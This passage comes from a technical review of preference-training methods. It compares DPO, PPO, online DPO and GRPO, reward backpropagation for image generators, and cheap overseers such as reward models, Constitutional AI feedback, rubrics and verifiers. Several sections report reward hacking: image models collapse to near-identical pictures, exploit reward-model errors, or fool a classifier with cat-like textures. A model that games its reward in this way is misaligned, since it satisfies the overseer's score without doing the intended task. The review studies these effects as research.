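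The implicit rewards ranked responses less accurately when the test responses were paraphrases or translations. Raising the implicit reward of one sentence may not raise that of another with the same meaning, and can even lower it. On mathematics and code, which were missing from the training data, the implicit rewards did as well or better, so the weakness concerns unfamiliar wording more than unfamiliar topics. These tests measured ranking accuracy, not the quality of the text a DPO policy writes, so they suggest a plausible cause for the gap in quality but don't prove it.

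### Does DPO match on-policy methods?

Published comparisons disagree. In the experiments by Ahmadian and colleagues, DPO beat PPO on dialogue but lost to leave-one-out REINFORCE.

The strongest results against DPO come from Xu, Fu and colleagues. On the Helpful and Harmless dialogues, GPT-4 preferred PPO's response 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, and the rest were ties. On competitive programming problems from CodeContests, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% after supervised fine-tuning, 22.4% after PPO and none after DPO. Much of its output after DPO was meaningless code.

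A score of zero looks more like a failed training run than a measure of what DPO can do. PPO also needed careful tuning. On APPS, another programming benchmark, supervised fine-tuning reached 38.6% on introductory problems, and a basic version of PPO lowered this to 18.0%. PPO reached 44.4% only after Xu, Fu and colleagues normalised the advantages, used much larger batches and slowly moved the reference model towards the policy.

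Their safety experiments are more informative because they changed DPO's data step by step. The starting model had been trained on a general instruction dataset, and the preference pairs came from a different source.

| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO, after fine-tuning on safe responses from the preference data | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs in which both responses are unsafe | 80.8% | 2.46 |
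| DPO with new pairs from the model itself, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |

Bringing the model and the data closer together removed most of DPO's safety disadvantage, but DPO still did not match PPO in both helpfulness and safety.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) found much smaller differences. It compared the two methods using the same starting models and the same preference data, with up to about 61,000 pairs per dataset. On average, PPO scored 1.3 points higher than DPO in reasoning, 2.9 higher in coding and 2.3 higher in safety, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. These results are probably a better guide to ordinary use than the collapse on CodeContests. Lambert summarises the comparisons by calling DPO "a hair behind", and considers the choice of algorithm far less important than the starting model and the data.

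### Online DPO

All these comparisons change both the loss and whether the policy trains on its own new text. Online DPO separates the two changes. The current policy generates several responses to a prompt, a reward model or verifier scores them, and the program applies the DPO loss to a higher-scoring response and a lower-scoring one.

Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta varied how often the model that generates the responses received the latest weights. In the offline version, it generated all the responses before training began. In the online version, it received new weights after every step, and in the "semi-online" versions, after every 5, 10 or 100 steps. All runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A verifier checked the mathematics answers, and a reward model picked the best and worst chat responses. The table gives accuracy on two mathematics tests and scores on two chat benchmarks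 judged by GPT-4o.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

With fresh samples, DPO did about as well as GRPO, which suggests that DPO's loss was not limiting its performance. The offline version did worse, even though its pairs came from the model it started from. Those pairs were on-policy at the first step but went out of date as the policy changed.

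The samples did not have to come from the latest weights. On mathematics, updating the generating model's weights every 100 steps gave 58.9% on Math500, as good as updating them every step. On chat, training with a 100-step interval was too unstable. Longer intervals let many machines generate responses in parallel without waiting for the trainer. However, Lanchantin and colleagues tested only one starting model, and their DPO runs often diverged suddenly until they changed the optimiser's settings. On mathematics, the policy's entropy collapsed in online DPO, as it did in GRPO.

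Online DPO loses most of DPO's computational savings because it again needs an inference engine, as well as a reward model or verifier. With a learned reward model, it loads the same three models as GRPO with a KL penalty, so the remaining saving is that each update trains on two responses rather than a whole group.

*DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) brings back sampling by combining DPO with PPO. The method first trains a model with DPO, then trains the policy with PPO, using the DPO model's log-ratio at each token as that token's reward. This makes credit assignment much more detailed. The combination beat ordinary PPO by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.1 on Arena-Hard, and matched PPO's performance with an eighth of the data.

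### DPO in current training recipes

DPO spread after a short delay, during which developers discovered that it needed surprisingly low learning rates. According to Lambert, the chat model Zephyr started the trend in October 2023, and Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron 4 340B followed. For Tülu 3, from late 2024, developers first fine-tuned the model on about a million examples, then trained it on about a million preference pairs, some of them with the model's own responses, and finished with a small run of reinforcement learning on checkable problems.

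Two open models from 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, were trained on preference pairs generated by other models. Qwen3 32B generated every preferred response, and the far smaller Qwen3 0.6B generated every rejected one. Lambert presents this as support for a rival theory, that the contrast between the two responses matters more than their source. It also fits the advice in *Unintentional Unalignment* to use pairs whose responses clearly differ. It doesn't contradict the online results, since stored data with a sharp contrast can be useful without being as good as fresh samples.

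The best-documented recipes for reasoning models rely on methods other than DPO. DeepSeek-R1's training alternated supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, and used reward models in the final stage to learn general preferences. It has since become common to merge specialised teachers through on-policy distillation, as in DeepSeek-V4, MiMo-V2-Flash and Nemotron 3 Ultra. Lambert's outline of this pattern has no DPO stage, though developers of the leading closed models publish too little to show whether they use DPO.

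Lambert still recommends that most practitioners start with DPO on AI-labelled preferences. Large laboratories now have less reason to avoid reinforcement learning, because they have already built the sampling and scoring systems that reasoning models need, and Lambert expects them to use it for preferences too.

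## Image generators: what happens when the reward can be differentiated

DPO avoids the discrete draw by not sampling during training. Image generators output arrays of continuous numbers rather than discrete tokens, so a reward model's gradient can pass from the score back to the generator's parameters. Developers of image generators mostly managed without reinforcement learning for a few years, but policy gradients spread through the field in 2025. That would be surprising if discreteness were the main reason alignment training relies on reinforcement learning.

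### From noise to picture

A text-to-image generator begins with an array of random numbers and turns it into a picture over a few dozen steps. Two closely related families work this way, diffusion models and flow matching models. The open models FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 belong to the flow matching family. At each step, the network reads the current array and the prompt and predicts a velocity, the direction in which the array should change. The program then moves the array a short distance:

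$$x_{i-1} = x_i - h_i\, v_\theta(x_i, c)$$

Here $x_N$ is pure noise, $x_0$ is the finished array, $c$ is the prompt and $h_i$ is the step size. In most systems, the array is a compressed version of the image, and a decoder network expands $x_0$ into pixels. The reward model then scores the pixels.

The randomness comes from the starting noise and, in some diffusion samplers, from fresh noise added at every step. None of this noise depends on the parameters. Every operation applied to it is smooth, so backpropagation can start at the score and pass through the reward model, the decoder and all the sampling steps, which gives a pathwise gradient.

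Backpropagation is difficult here because the chain is long. The same parameters act at every step, so the full gradient is a sum of one contribution per step. An early step's contribution passes back through all the later steps, and each one multiplies it by the matrix $I - h_i\, \partial v_\theta / \partial x_i$. If every step enlarged the gradient by 20%, crossing 49 steps would multiply it by about 7,600. If every step shrank it by 20%, only 0.002% would be left. Backpropagation also needs the network's intermediate results from every step, and for a large model these do not fit in memory.

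### DRaFT

*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) showed that backpropagation through the whole sampling chain was feasible. Its method, DRaFT, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 sampling steps. To save memory, it trained only small LoRA adapters and stored only the array at the start of each step, recomputing everything else during the backward pass.

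A small network trained on human ratings gave the first reward, an aesthetic score from 1 to 10. The prompts were the names of 45 common animals. Clark and colleagues compared DRaFT with DDPO, a policy-gradient method from the same year that treats each denoising step as an action and applies REINFORCE with importance weights like PPO's. DDPO reached a score of 7.4 after 50,000 reward queries. DRaFT maximised the score more than 200 times faster. If that ratio refers to reward queries, DRaFT needed fewer than 250.

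A toy generator shows why the gap can be so large. Let each of $d$ pixels be its own parameter, currently 0, plus independent standard normal noise, and let the reward be the sum of all the pixels. The true gradient is 1 for every pixel, and a pathwise gradient gives exactly 1 on every draw. REINFORCE multiplies the total reward by each pixel's noise, so the noise in all the other pixels enters the estimate:

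$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g_i) = d + 1$$

A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 numbers, so the standard deviation is about 887. Real generators are less extreme because their parameters change many pixels together.

Clark and colleagues also tested a variant called DRaFT-K, in which a stop-gradient lets the reward's gradient pass through only the last $K$ sampling steps. They trained each version for 10,000 updates on HPSv2, a reward model that learned from people's choices between pairs of images.

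| Steps that receive the gradient | HPSv2 score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.2695 |
| All 50 | 0.3033 |
| Last 30 | 0.3116 |
| Last 10 | 0.3431 |
| Last 5 | 0.3500 |
| Last 1 | 0.3467 |
| Last 1, averaged over extra noise (DRaFT-LV) | 0.3536 |

Differentiating through all 50 sampling steps gave the worst result, even though it took the most computation per update. The gradient norm exploded as $K$, the number of final steps differentiated through, grew. Clipping the gradient to a small norm helped the 50-step version, but it still did worse, while the one-step version trained equally well however much the gradient was clipped. Using the last five steps gave a slightly higher score than using only the last, but the last step alone gave the best reward for the compute. DRaFT-LV improves on the one-step version by adding fresh noise to the finished image several times, removing it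 each time and combining the gradients, which about doubled the speed of learning.

A one-step gradient leaves out most of the true gradient. Clark and colleagues found that it was nearly at right angles to gradients computed through more than 30 steps. Training with the one-step gradient can still change the whole image because the same adapters act at every step of sampling. When they switched the adapters on for only the last few steps, the images hardly changed. A substantial effect required 10 to 20 steps.

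ReFL, another method from 2023, uses a similar shortcut. It stops denoising at a random step near the end, predicts the finished image directly, scores that prediction and backpropagates through the prediction step. Clark and colleagues measured an HPSv2 score of 0.3427 for ReFL and found that DRaFT-LV learned about twice as fast.

In the aesthetic experiment, the images improved at first. Then the model collapsed, producing nearly the same high-scoring picture each time. Clark and colleagues randomly switched off up to 95% of the reward network's units to make it harder to exploit, but the model still collapsed. They also added a bonus for differences between images in the same batch. This restored some variety, but it lowered the aesthetic score and made the pictures overly stylised.

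### When an exact gradient misleads

Robotics researchers had already run into the trouble with long chains, because a physics simulator can also be differentiable. A program can then calculate exactly how changing the parameters of a robot's controller would change its final reward. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) compared these exact gradients with REINFORCE and found two ways they can be worse.

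One problem is that the gradient estimate can be biased when the reward is discontinuous. Suppose a robot throws a ball at a wall, and the reward is 1 if the ball clears the wall and 0 if it doesn't. Let the height of the throw, measured from the top of the wall, be $\theta$ plus standard normal noise. At $\theta = 0$, the expected reward rises with a slope of 0.40. But the reward jumps from 0 to 1 at the top of the wall, so, as with a sampled token, the derivative for any single throw is 0. Averaging these derivatives over any number of throws therefore gives 0 instead of 0.40, and their variance is also 0, so it doesn't reveal the error.

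Simulators often replace such jumps with steep ramps, which makes the estimated gradient correct on average but still zero in most batches. If the reward climbs from 0 to 1 over a height of 0.01, the derivative is 100 for the 0.4% of throws that land on the ramp and 0 for the rest. About two-thirds of all batches of 100 throws contain no throw on the ramp, so their estimated gradient is exactly zero. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias. REINFORCE, which compares throws that cleared the wall with throws that did not, has a standard error of about 0.06 on the same 100 throws.

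The other problem is variance. In stiff or chaotic systems, derivatives compound from step to step. If each of 50 steps multiplies the gradient by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, the product has a mean of 1 but a standard deviation of about 265. Suh and colleagues therefore recommend combining the two estimators, using exact gradients where the landscape is smooth and scored samples near a discontinuity.

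Reward models for images are smooth networks, so discontinuities matter little when the reward is a preference score. They matter a great deal when the reward is a count, because if a prompt asks for four apples and the picture shows three, no small change to the pixels will alter the count. Derivatives also compound over any long sampling chain, whatever the reward.

### GRPO reaches image generation

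Applying a policy gradient to a flow matching model takes some work because REINFORCE needs the probability of each sample. Nahim, Khan and Ju (2026), in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this probability is much harder to compute for a flow than for an ordinary normal distribution. Language models have nearly the opposite problem, since they give the probability of every token they write but lack the pathwise gradient that a flow model offers.

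Two methods from May 2025 solved this by adding randomness on purpose. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, and Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DanceGRPO*, add noise at every step and adjust the predicted direction to compensate, so that in theory the model's distribution of images stays the same. Each step is then a draw from a normal distribution with a known mean $\mu_\theta$ and standard deviation $s_i$, and its log-probability is simple:

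$$\log p_\theta(x_{i-1} \mid x_i, c) = -\frac{\lVert x_{i-1} - \mu_\theta(x_i, c) \rVert^2}{2 s_i^2} + \text{constant}$$

From there, both methods treat the steps like tokens and use GRPO's group baseline, comparing several images for the same prompt.

Liu and colleagues chose rewards that a program can check. The GenEval benchmark uses an object detector to test whether an image has the right objects, numbers, colours and positions. The reward for counting is one minus the relative error, so an image with three apples earns 0.75 if the prompt asked for four. The reward for rendering text falls with each wrong letter. Training raised the GenEval accuracy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 63% to 95%, and its accuracy in rendering text from 59% to 92%. The researchers also found that the model could learn from rough images made in 10 steps, although it uses 40 after training.

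Xue and colleagues ran a broader study, training four models on images and video with more than 10,000 prompts. They compared their method with earlier ones on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows two separate sets of runs. One was trained on HPSv2.1, a later version of the preference model, and the other on the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt.

| Method | HPSv2.1 | CLIP score |
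|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.239 | 0.363 |
| DPO, online version | 0.241 | 0.367 |
| DDPO | 0.297 | 0.381 |
| ReFL | 0.357 | 0.418 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.365 | 0.421 |

DanceGRPO performed best, but ReFL, which uses the reward's gradient, achieved 94% of DanceGRPO's gain on HPSv2.1. DanceGRPO outperformed DDPO, the older policy-gradient method, by a much larger margin.

*Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes rapid growth in this line of work since mid-2025, with applications to video, 3D objects, speech enhancement and robot control.

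### The reasons for using policy gradients

Xue and colleagues report that production image models before their work relied mainly on DPO and ReFL because policy gradients had been unstable at scale. DDPO and a similar method had trouble with more than about 100 prompts, and DDPO's objective always diverged when Xue and colleagues applied it to flow models. So until 2025, developers with a differentiable generator tended to avoid reinforcement learning, much as one would expect if discreteness made it necessary for text.

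Xue and colleagues object that ReFL needs a differentiable reward, takes too much memory for video and requires extensive engineering. Liu and colleagues list direct gradients among five existing approaches without arguing against them. They say they were motivated by the success of reinforcement learning in reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which Xue and colleagues also cite as an inspiration.

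This suggests that part of GRPO's popularity for images came from its use in text. *LeapAlign* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes roughly this point. It notes that GRPO was designed for language models, which need policy gradients because text generation is not differentiable, and that it brings considerable variance to flow models, which are differentiable. LeapAlign was a project of ByteDance's Seed team, as was DanceGRPO.

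#### Memory and stability

LeapAlign addresses the memory problem by separating image generation from the gradient's path. It generates an image in 25 steps without storing anything for backpropagation, then picks two of the steps at random and builds a shortcut that leaps from the first to the second and from there to the finished image. A stop-gradient, used as in the straight-through estimator, makes the shortcut end at the generated image, so the reward model scores that image rather than a blurry prediction. The gradient passes through only two network calls, however long the original chain was, and because the chosen steps vary, early ones also receive training. Early steps largely determine an image's layout, which Liang and colleagues found that ReFL and DRaFT-LV left largely unchanged.

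With two steps, the gradient has a direct term for each step and a nested term for the earlier step's effect through the later one. Liang and colleagues multiply the nested term by 0.3 to keep it from growing too large. When they removed it, the HPSv2.1 score of their FLUX model fell only from 0.4092 to 0.4064.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*, found that a single long leap can land far from the real image, so that the reward's gradient is computed for a different image from the one the leap predicted. In their LeapAlign runs, spikes in this error coincided with collapses in the reward. They tested three alternatives, which they call FlowBP. The simplest, FlowBP-Sparse, replays the original chain exactly but sends the gradient to only a few randomly chosen steps, with no path between them. FlowBP-Lagrange keeps the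 two leaps and makes them more accurate by using the velocities at several points along each.

All the methods in the next table used the gradient of HPSv2.1 to train FLUX.1-dev, a 12-billion-parameter model. None of them trained on ImageReward, a separate preference model.

| Method | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.3016 | 1.009 | 63.3% |
| ReFL | 0.3930 | 1.392 | 65.9% |
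| DRaFT-LV | 0.3900 | 1.391 | 68.3% |
| LeapAlign | 0.4063 | 1.437 | 67.4% |
| FlowBP-Sparse | 0.4081 | 1.474 | 68.2% |
| FlowBP-Lagrange | 0.4134 | 1.491 | 69.9% |

FlowBP-Sparse discards every interaction between steps and still slightly outperforms LeapAlign. ReFL, now three years old, achieves 82% of the best method's gain on HPSv2.1. So the successful direct-gradient methods keep the reward's exact gradient with respect to the image but approximate most of the gradient through the sampling chain, which introduces bias but keeps the gradient from exploding. Gumbel-Softmax involves a similar trade-off, although here no discrete sampling step requires it.

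For images, memory and stability are no longer strong reasons to avoid direct gradients. Liang and colleagues trained all of FLUX's parameters on 16 GPUs, and Xue and colleagues used 32 for models of this type. This conclusion does not extend to video. Xue and colleagues needed 64 GPUs for text-to-video training, and Liang and colleagues leave video to future work.

#### Black-box rewards

The requirement for a differentiable reward has held up better. Liang and colleagues also tried to improve GenEval performance but could not train on the benchmark's own rules, so they used GenEval-style prompts with HPSv2.1 as the reward. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 74.2%. Flow-GRPO, which used the rules themselves as the reward, raised a different model's accuracy from 63% to 95%. The two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap to the reward, but direct gradients need a differentiable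 substitute for measures like GenEval's rules, which a policy gradient can train on directly.

When a reward is not differentiable, one can often build a differentiable substitute. JPEG compression is not differentiable in the usual software libraries, so Clark and colleagues rewrote it in a differentiable form and trained a model to draw images that compress well. They also used an object detector's confidence scores, which vary smoothly, to remove people from pictures of a farmers' market and to add strawberries to bowls of fruit. In their view, reinforcement learning throws away useful information whenever the reward's gradient is available.

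This argument for policy gradients also applies more to Flow-GRPO than to DanceGRPO. Most of DanceGRPO's rewards came from neural networks, which are in principle differentiable. The exception was an experiment that set the reward to 1 if the preference score was above 0.28 and to 0 otherwise. DanceGRPO learned from this reward even though the reward's gradient was zero for every image.

### Does a direct gradient make reward hacking worse?

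DRaFT's collapse into near-identical images makes direct gradients look dangerous. A plausible reason is that a direct gradient can point towards pixel changes that appear in none of the model's samples, including changes that exploit an error in the reward model, whereas a policy gradient can only reinforce images that the model already generates occasionally.

Clark and colleagues tested an extreme case by rewarding the generator when an image classifier mistook its bears, dogs and mice for cats. The model learned to keep each animal's shape but give it a cat-like texture. These changes were visible, unlike the imperceptible noise that can fool a classifier when an attacker edits individual pixels. This is probably because training changes the model's weights, and the same weights have to work for every prompt and starting noise. Heavy optimization still produced nonsense, such as an octopus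 with more than eight arms from a model rewarded for images that compress badly.

Policy gradients lead to similar failures, however. When Liu and colleagues trained on a human preference score without a KL penalty, image variety collapsed. Xue and colleagues found that different starting noise tended to give similar images after training, and that training on HPSv2.1 alone produced an unnatural, "oily" look. On FLUX, it raised the HPSv2.1 score from 0.304 to 0.372, but GenEval accuracy fell from 65.9% to 56.1%. Adding the CLIP score as a second reward raised GenEval accuracy to 68.7%, but the HPSv2.1 score then reached only 0.343.

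FlowBP-Lagrange raised the same reward on the same base model further, to 0.413, and its GenEval accuracy also rose. The two projects used different sampling settings, so this does not prove that direct gradients are safer, but it is evidence against the idea that they are always worse. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* describes visual models as more susceptible to reward hacking. If so, reward hacking depends on the domain as well as on the type of gradient.

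An optimiser that needs a two-hundredth of the samples also reaches the reward model's errors sooner, but stopping earlier is only a partial remedy. Clark and colleagues trained models on HPSv2 and checked them with PickScore, another preference model. Early stopping helped, but less than finishing training and then scaling down the adapters, which moves the model part of the way back to the original. Liu and colleagues likewise found that a KL penalty does more than stop training early. With a suitable penalty, their policy gradient took longer to reach the same reward as without one, but it kept the image quality. For both kinds of gradient, the damage therefore depends on the path training takes as well as on how far the model moves from the original.

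The safeguards in the 2026 methods are weak by comparison. Liang and colleagues use a loss that stops rewarding an image once its HPSv2.1 score passes a threshold, which they present as protection against reward hacking. They set the threshold at 0.55, but their trained model averages 0.41, so the limit probably rarely took effect. Wang and colleagues used the same threshold. Both groups show that scores from other preference models also rose, but this is only partly reassuring because the preference models are not fully independent. HPSv2 and PickScore, for instance, started from the same image-text network, and training could exploit a weakness they share. The headline results of both papers also lack a measure of diversity, which DRaFT lost first.

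The evidence so far supports "faster" but leaves "worse" open. Settling whether it is worse would require training the same model on the same reward with both kinds of gradient, stopping each run at the same reward or the same distance from the original model, and comparing the images.

### What a fair comparison would hold equal

Comparisons of how well the two approaches work have similar gaps, and the ranking depends partly on who ran the test. In Xue and colleagues' experiments, ReFL scored lower than DanceGRPO on HPSv2.1. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, ReFL scored 0.385 and MixGRPO, a variant of GRPO for flow models, scored 0.369. MixGRPO was also at a disadvantage on this measure because its developers had trained it on three rewards at once. On ImageReward, one of the other two, MixGRPO scored 1.616 and LeapAlign 1.510.

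The GenEval experiment by Liang and colleagues comes closest to a fair test. They trained FLUX with LeapAlign and with MixGRPO, using the same reward, prompts and number of iterations. LeapAlign scored 74.2% overall and MixGRPO 72.3%. MixGRPO was better at counting (80.0% against 72.5%), while LeapAlign was better at positions and at matching colours to objects.

But the same number of iterations can take very different amounts of computation. In Xue and colleagues' published settings, each iteration of DanceGRPO uses 32 prompts with 12 images each, or 384 images, and computes gradients at 60% of the sampling steps. LeapAlign uses a batch of 64 and computes gradients at two steps. An iteration of DanceGRPO therefore takes more than ten times as much computation as one of LeapAlign, assuming the same resolution, 25 sampling steps, and a backward pass that takes twice the work of a forward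 pass.

This rough count makes the results for direct gradients look stronger. Liang and colleagues also tested the published DanceGRPO model, which had trained on HPSv2.1 for as many iterations as LeapAlign. On HPSv3, a newer preference model that neither had trained on, FLUX scored 13.50 before training, 14.83 after DanceGRPO and 15.77 after LeapAlign. If the published model used the settings above, LeapAlign gained about 70% more with less than a tenth of the computation. But they tested both models with the resolution and guidance they had used to train LeapAlign, which may have favoured LeapAlign.

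A fair test would start from one base model and give both methods the same differentiable reward, prompts and number of GPU hours, with equal effort spent on tuning. It would compare the results at equal KL divergence from the original model. The noisy version of the sampler makes this possible, because the divergence at each step is then a scaled squared difference between the two models' velocities. People would judge the images, and a separate measure would track diversity. None of the experiments described here meets all of these conditions. Human artists preferred Xue and colleagues' trained models to the same models before training, but they did not compare them with models trained by a direct gradient.

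## How the need for scored samples affected the choice of overseer

To train on a reward, a developer needs something to supply it: a person, another model or a program. This overseer decides which responses count as good. Developers of language models have moved from human raters towards automated overseers, and the sampling step may help to explain why. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

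1. Reward gradients do not pass through sampled text.
2. The methods that get around this need only a score, a ranking or a pass/fail result for each response.
3. On-policy methods need a very large number of these results.
4. Training therefore favoured overseers that score responses cheaply and at scale.

Lu and colleagues cited the first premise when they chose REINFORCE. The designers of the overseers described below often mention cost, but they do not give discrete text as a reason. The link between discrete text and their choice of overseer is therefore an inference.

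### How well the premises hold

The first premise has an exception in Gumbel-Softmax, but that method's gradient is biased and it works only with a differentiable scorer.

The second premise describes a minimum, and some methods can use more. PPO accepts a separate reward for each token, and on-policy distillation relies on one, so policy gradients do not require an overseer to judge whole responses.

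The number of judgements depends on the method. Offline DPO needs none during training, while Ziegler and colleagues ran 2 million episodes. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 20,000 medical prompts with 16 responses each, so one pass through the prompts requires 320,000 scores. In one version of their method, a judge checks each response against 7 to 20 criteria, or 2.2 to 6.4 million judgements per pass.

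Training needed so many scored samples only partly because text is discrete. A pathwise gradient would also need newly scored samples throughout training, because the policy keeps changing, but it would probably need fewer. If the reduction were as large as DRaFT's was for images, developers could have afforded more expensive overseers.

### What a judgement costs

Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference costs between about $1 and more than $10, and one AI preference costs less than $0.01. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that comparing two summaries of a Reddit post cost $0.67 with a person and $0.06 with a language model. The $0.67 is for 304 words at a commercial rate of $0.11 per 50 words. It excludes the cost of training the annotators, and the $0.06 excludes the cost of setting up the labelling system.

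The 320,000 scores in the medical example would cost about $214,000 at $0.67 each, or $3,200 at one cent each. Speed also matters, because an on-policy program cannot update the model until the scores arrive. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that developers usually collect human labels offline, which delays training and makes the labels more outdated as the policy changes.

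Automated overseers still depend on people, but people do their part less often:

| Overseer | What people supply | Cost of one more judgement | What it can judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | Every judgement | About $1 to over $10 | Anything a person can assess |
| Reward model | Thousands of comparisons | One pass through a network | Text similar to its training data |
| AI feedback under written principles | A list of principles | Less than $0.01 | Qualities the principles describe and the model can recognise |
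| Rubric-based judge | Criteria or a reference answer for each prompt | One or more calls to a language model | Open-ended tasks with describable criteria |
| Verifier | An answer or a set of tests for each problem | Running a short program | Final answers and the behaviour of code |

### From human raters to reward models

In *RLHF Deciphered*, Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) write that a reward model serves both to turn human preferences into a numerical reward that reinforcement learning can use and to reduce the cost of collecting feedback during training. This approach assumes that learning to judge text takes fewer labelled examples than learning to write it. Ranking also gets more data from each rater, because ordering four responses produces six pairwise comparisons.

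Cost is a documented reason for using reward models, but they did not originate with discrete text. Chaudhari and colleagues recount that RLHF first became popular for Atari games and simulated robots, where nobody had written down a reward function. Developers later applied it to language models.

The earlier history of text generation is also partial evidence against the claim that training favours cheap overseers. BLEU and ROUGE take very little compute, and researchers were already using them as rewards in 2015. However, these metrics often disagree with human judgement, so developers replaced them with human preferences, which cost far more to collect. Cost still limited which overseers were practical, but developers were willing to pay more for better judgements.

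A reward model must also score responses very different from those that people labelled. Chaudhari and colleagues note that the labelled examples cover a tiny fraction of possible prompts and responses, so the model often gives wrong scores on the rest. Policy training then raises the probability of responses that were mistakenly given high scores.

### AI feedback under written principles

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, replaced human labels for harmfulness with judgements by a language model. The researchers started with a model trained with RLHF to be helpful, which would also help with harmful requests. They had it answer prompts designed to elicit harmful responses, criticise each answer according to a written principle, and rewrite it. They repeated the criticism and rewriting several times, drawing principles at random from a list of 16, and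 fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.

The fine-tuned model then wrote two responses to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model took both responses and a principle as input and answered a multiple-choice question about which response was better. The probabilities it gave to the two options became the label, so the label also reflected how close the choice was. This produced 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness. Bai and colleagues combined them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a reward model on both, and ran reinforcement learning as before.

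During reinforcement learning, the reward model, rather than the feedback model, scored the policy's responses to a pool of about 1.28 million prompts. This two-step arrangement saves computation, but Bai and colleagues present it as following the RLHF recipe.

"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" lists four motives: using AI to help supervise other AI, ending the evasive refusals of an earlier assistant, making the assistant's governing principles easier to inspect, and changing the training objective without collecting new human labels. The last concerns time and cost. The first also concerns future systems whose work people could not easily judge, a problem that would remain even if human labels were free.

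Human raters found the resulting models more harmless than models trained on human harmlessness labels. But with too much training, the models became overly harsh or added stock reassurances to most answers to harmful prompts. When the feedback model reasoned in words before choosing, its labels could be overconfident, with probabilities close to 0 or 1. Restricting these probabilities to between 40% and 60% improved the policy's behaviour.

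Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data have high noise and low bias, while AI preference data have low noise and high bias. Over many training samples, noise partly cancels out, but bias keeps rewarding the same mistake. A cheap overseer can therefore supply more judgements without making the reward more reliable.

### Rubrics and verifiers

A rubric divides a judgement into separate criteria. Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI had a language model write a rubric for each prompt, based on a reference answer. They then weighted each criterion $c_j$, which is 1 if the response meets it and 0 otherwise:

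$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

"Essential" criteria had a weight of 1, "important" ones 0.7 and "optional" ones 0.3. Suppose a rubric has two essential criteria, one important and one optional. A response that misses only the important one gets a reward of $2.3/3 = 0.77$. In an alternative version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10.

Gunjal and colleagues wanted to extend reinforcement learning to tasks without a checkable answer. They considered ordinary reward models a poor substitute because these need many comparisons and tend to learn superficial features such as length. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, the model trained on the judge's rubric-based ratings scored up to 31% higher, in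 relative terms, than one trained with a judge that had no rubric.

In a smaller experiment on HealthBench, training with a judge that had no rubric gave a score of 23.9%. Rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer raised the score to 32.0%, and rubrics it wrote with one raised it to 35.9%. Rubrics written by people gave 34.8%. One good reference answer per prompt therefore helped about as much as a human-written rubric, and the program could reuse it for every response to that prompt.

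Verifiers take this reuse furthest. Gunjal and colleagues treat them as a rubric with a single criterion, such as whether the final answer matches a known one. Verifiers take little compute to run, but they cover few tasks and are sometimes wrong. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) note in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that mathematics verifiers sometimes parse an answer incorrectly and usually don't check the intermediate steps, while unit tests can never cover everything a program might do.

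### When errors in the reward matter

A cheap overseer makes mistakes, and Shang and colleagues show that their effect depends on the policy as well as on the size of the error. In the simplest version of their analysis, each response has its own independent logit $z_y$, which changes during training at the rate

$$\frac{dz_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. An error on a response that the policy almost never writes has little effect, because $\pi(y)$ is close to zero. An error that gives a poor response a high reward is harmful if the policy writes it often enough. More surprisingly, some errors speed up learning.

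Suppose a policy writes a wrong answer 80% of the time, a partly correct one 19% and a correct one 1%. If the rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1 respectively, the average reward is 0.105. The logit of the partly correct answer rises at a rate of $0.19 \times 0.395 = 0.075$, and that of the correct answer at only $0.01 \times 0.895 = 0.009$. Training therefore mostly reinforces the partly correct answer. If the overseer gives partly correct answers a reward of 0, the correct answer's logit rises at about 0.010, while the partly correct answer's logit falls.

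Shang and colleagues prove that the attraction to mediocre responses can stall training for an arbitrarily long time. They also find in experiments that partial credit can slow learning when the initial model produces partly correct answers much more often than fully correct ones. A pass/fail verifier can therefore provide a better training signal than a more informative score, which is a reason to use one in addition to its low cost.

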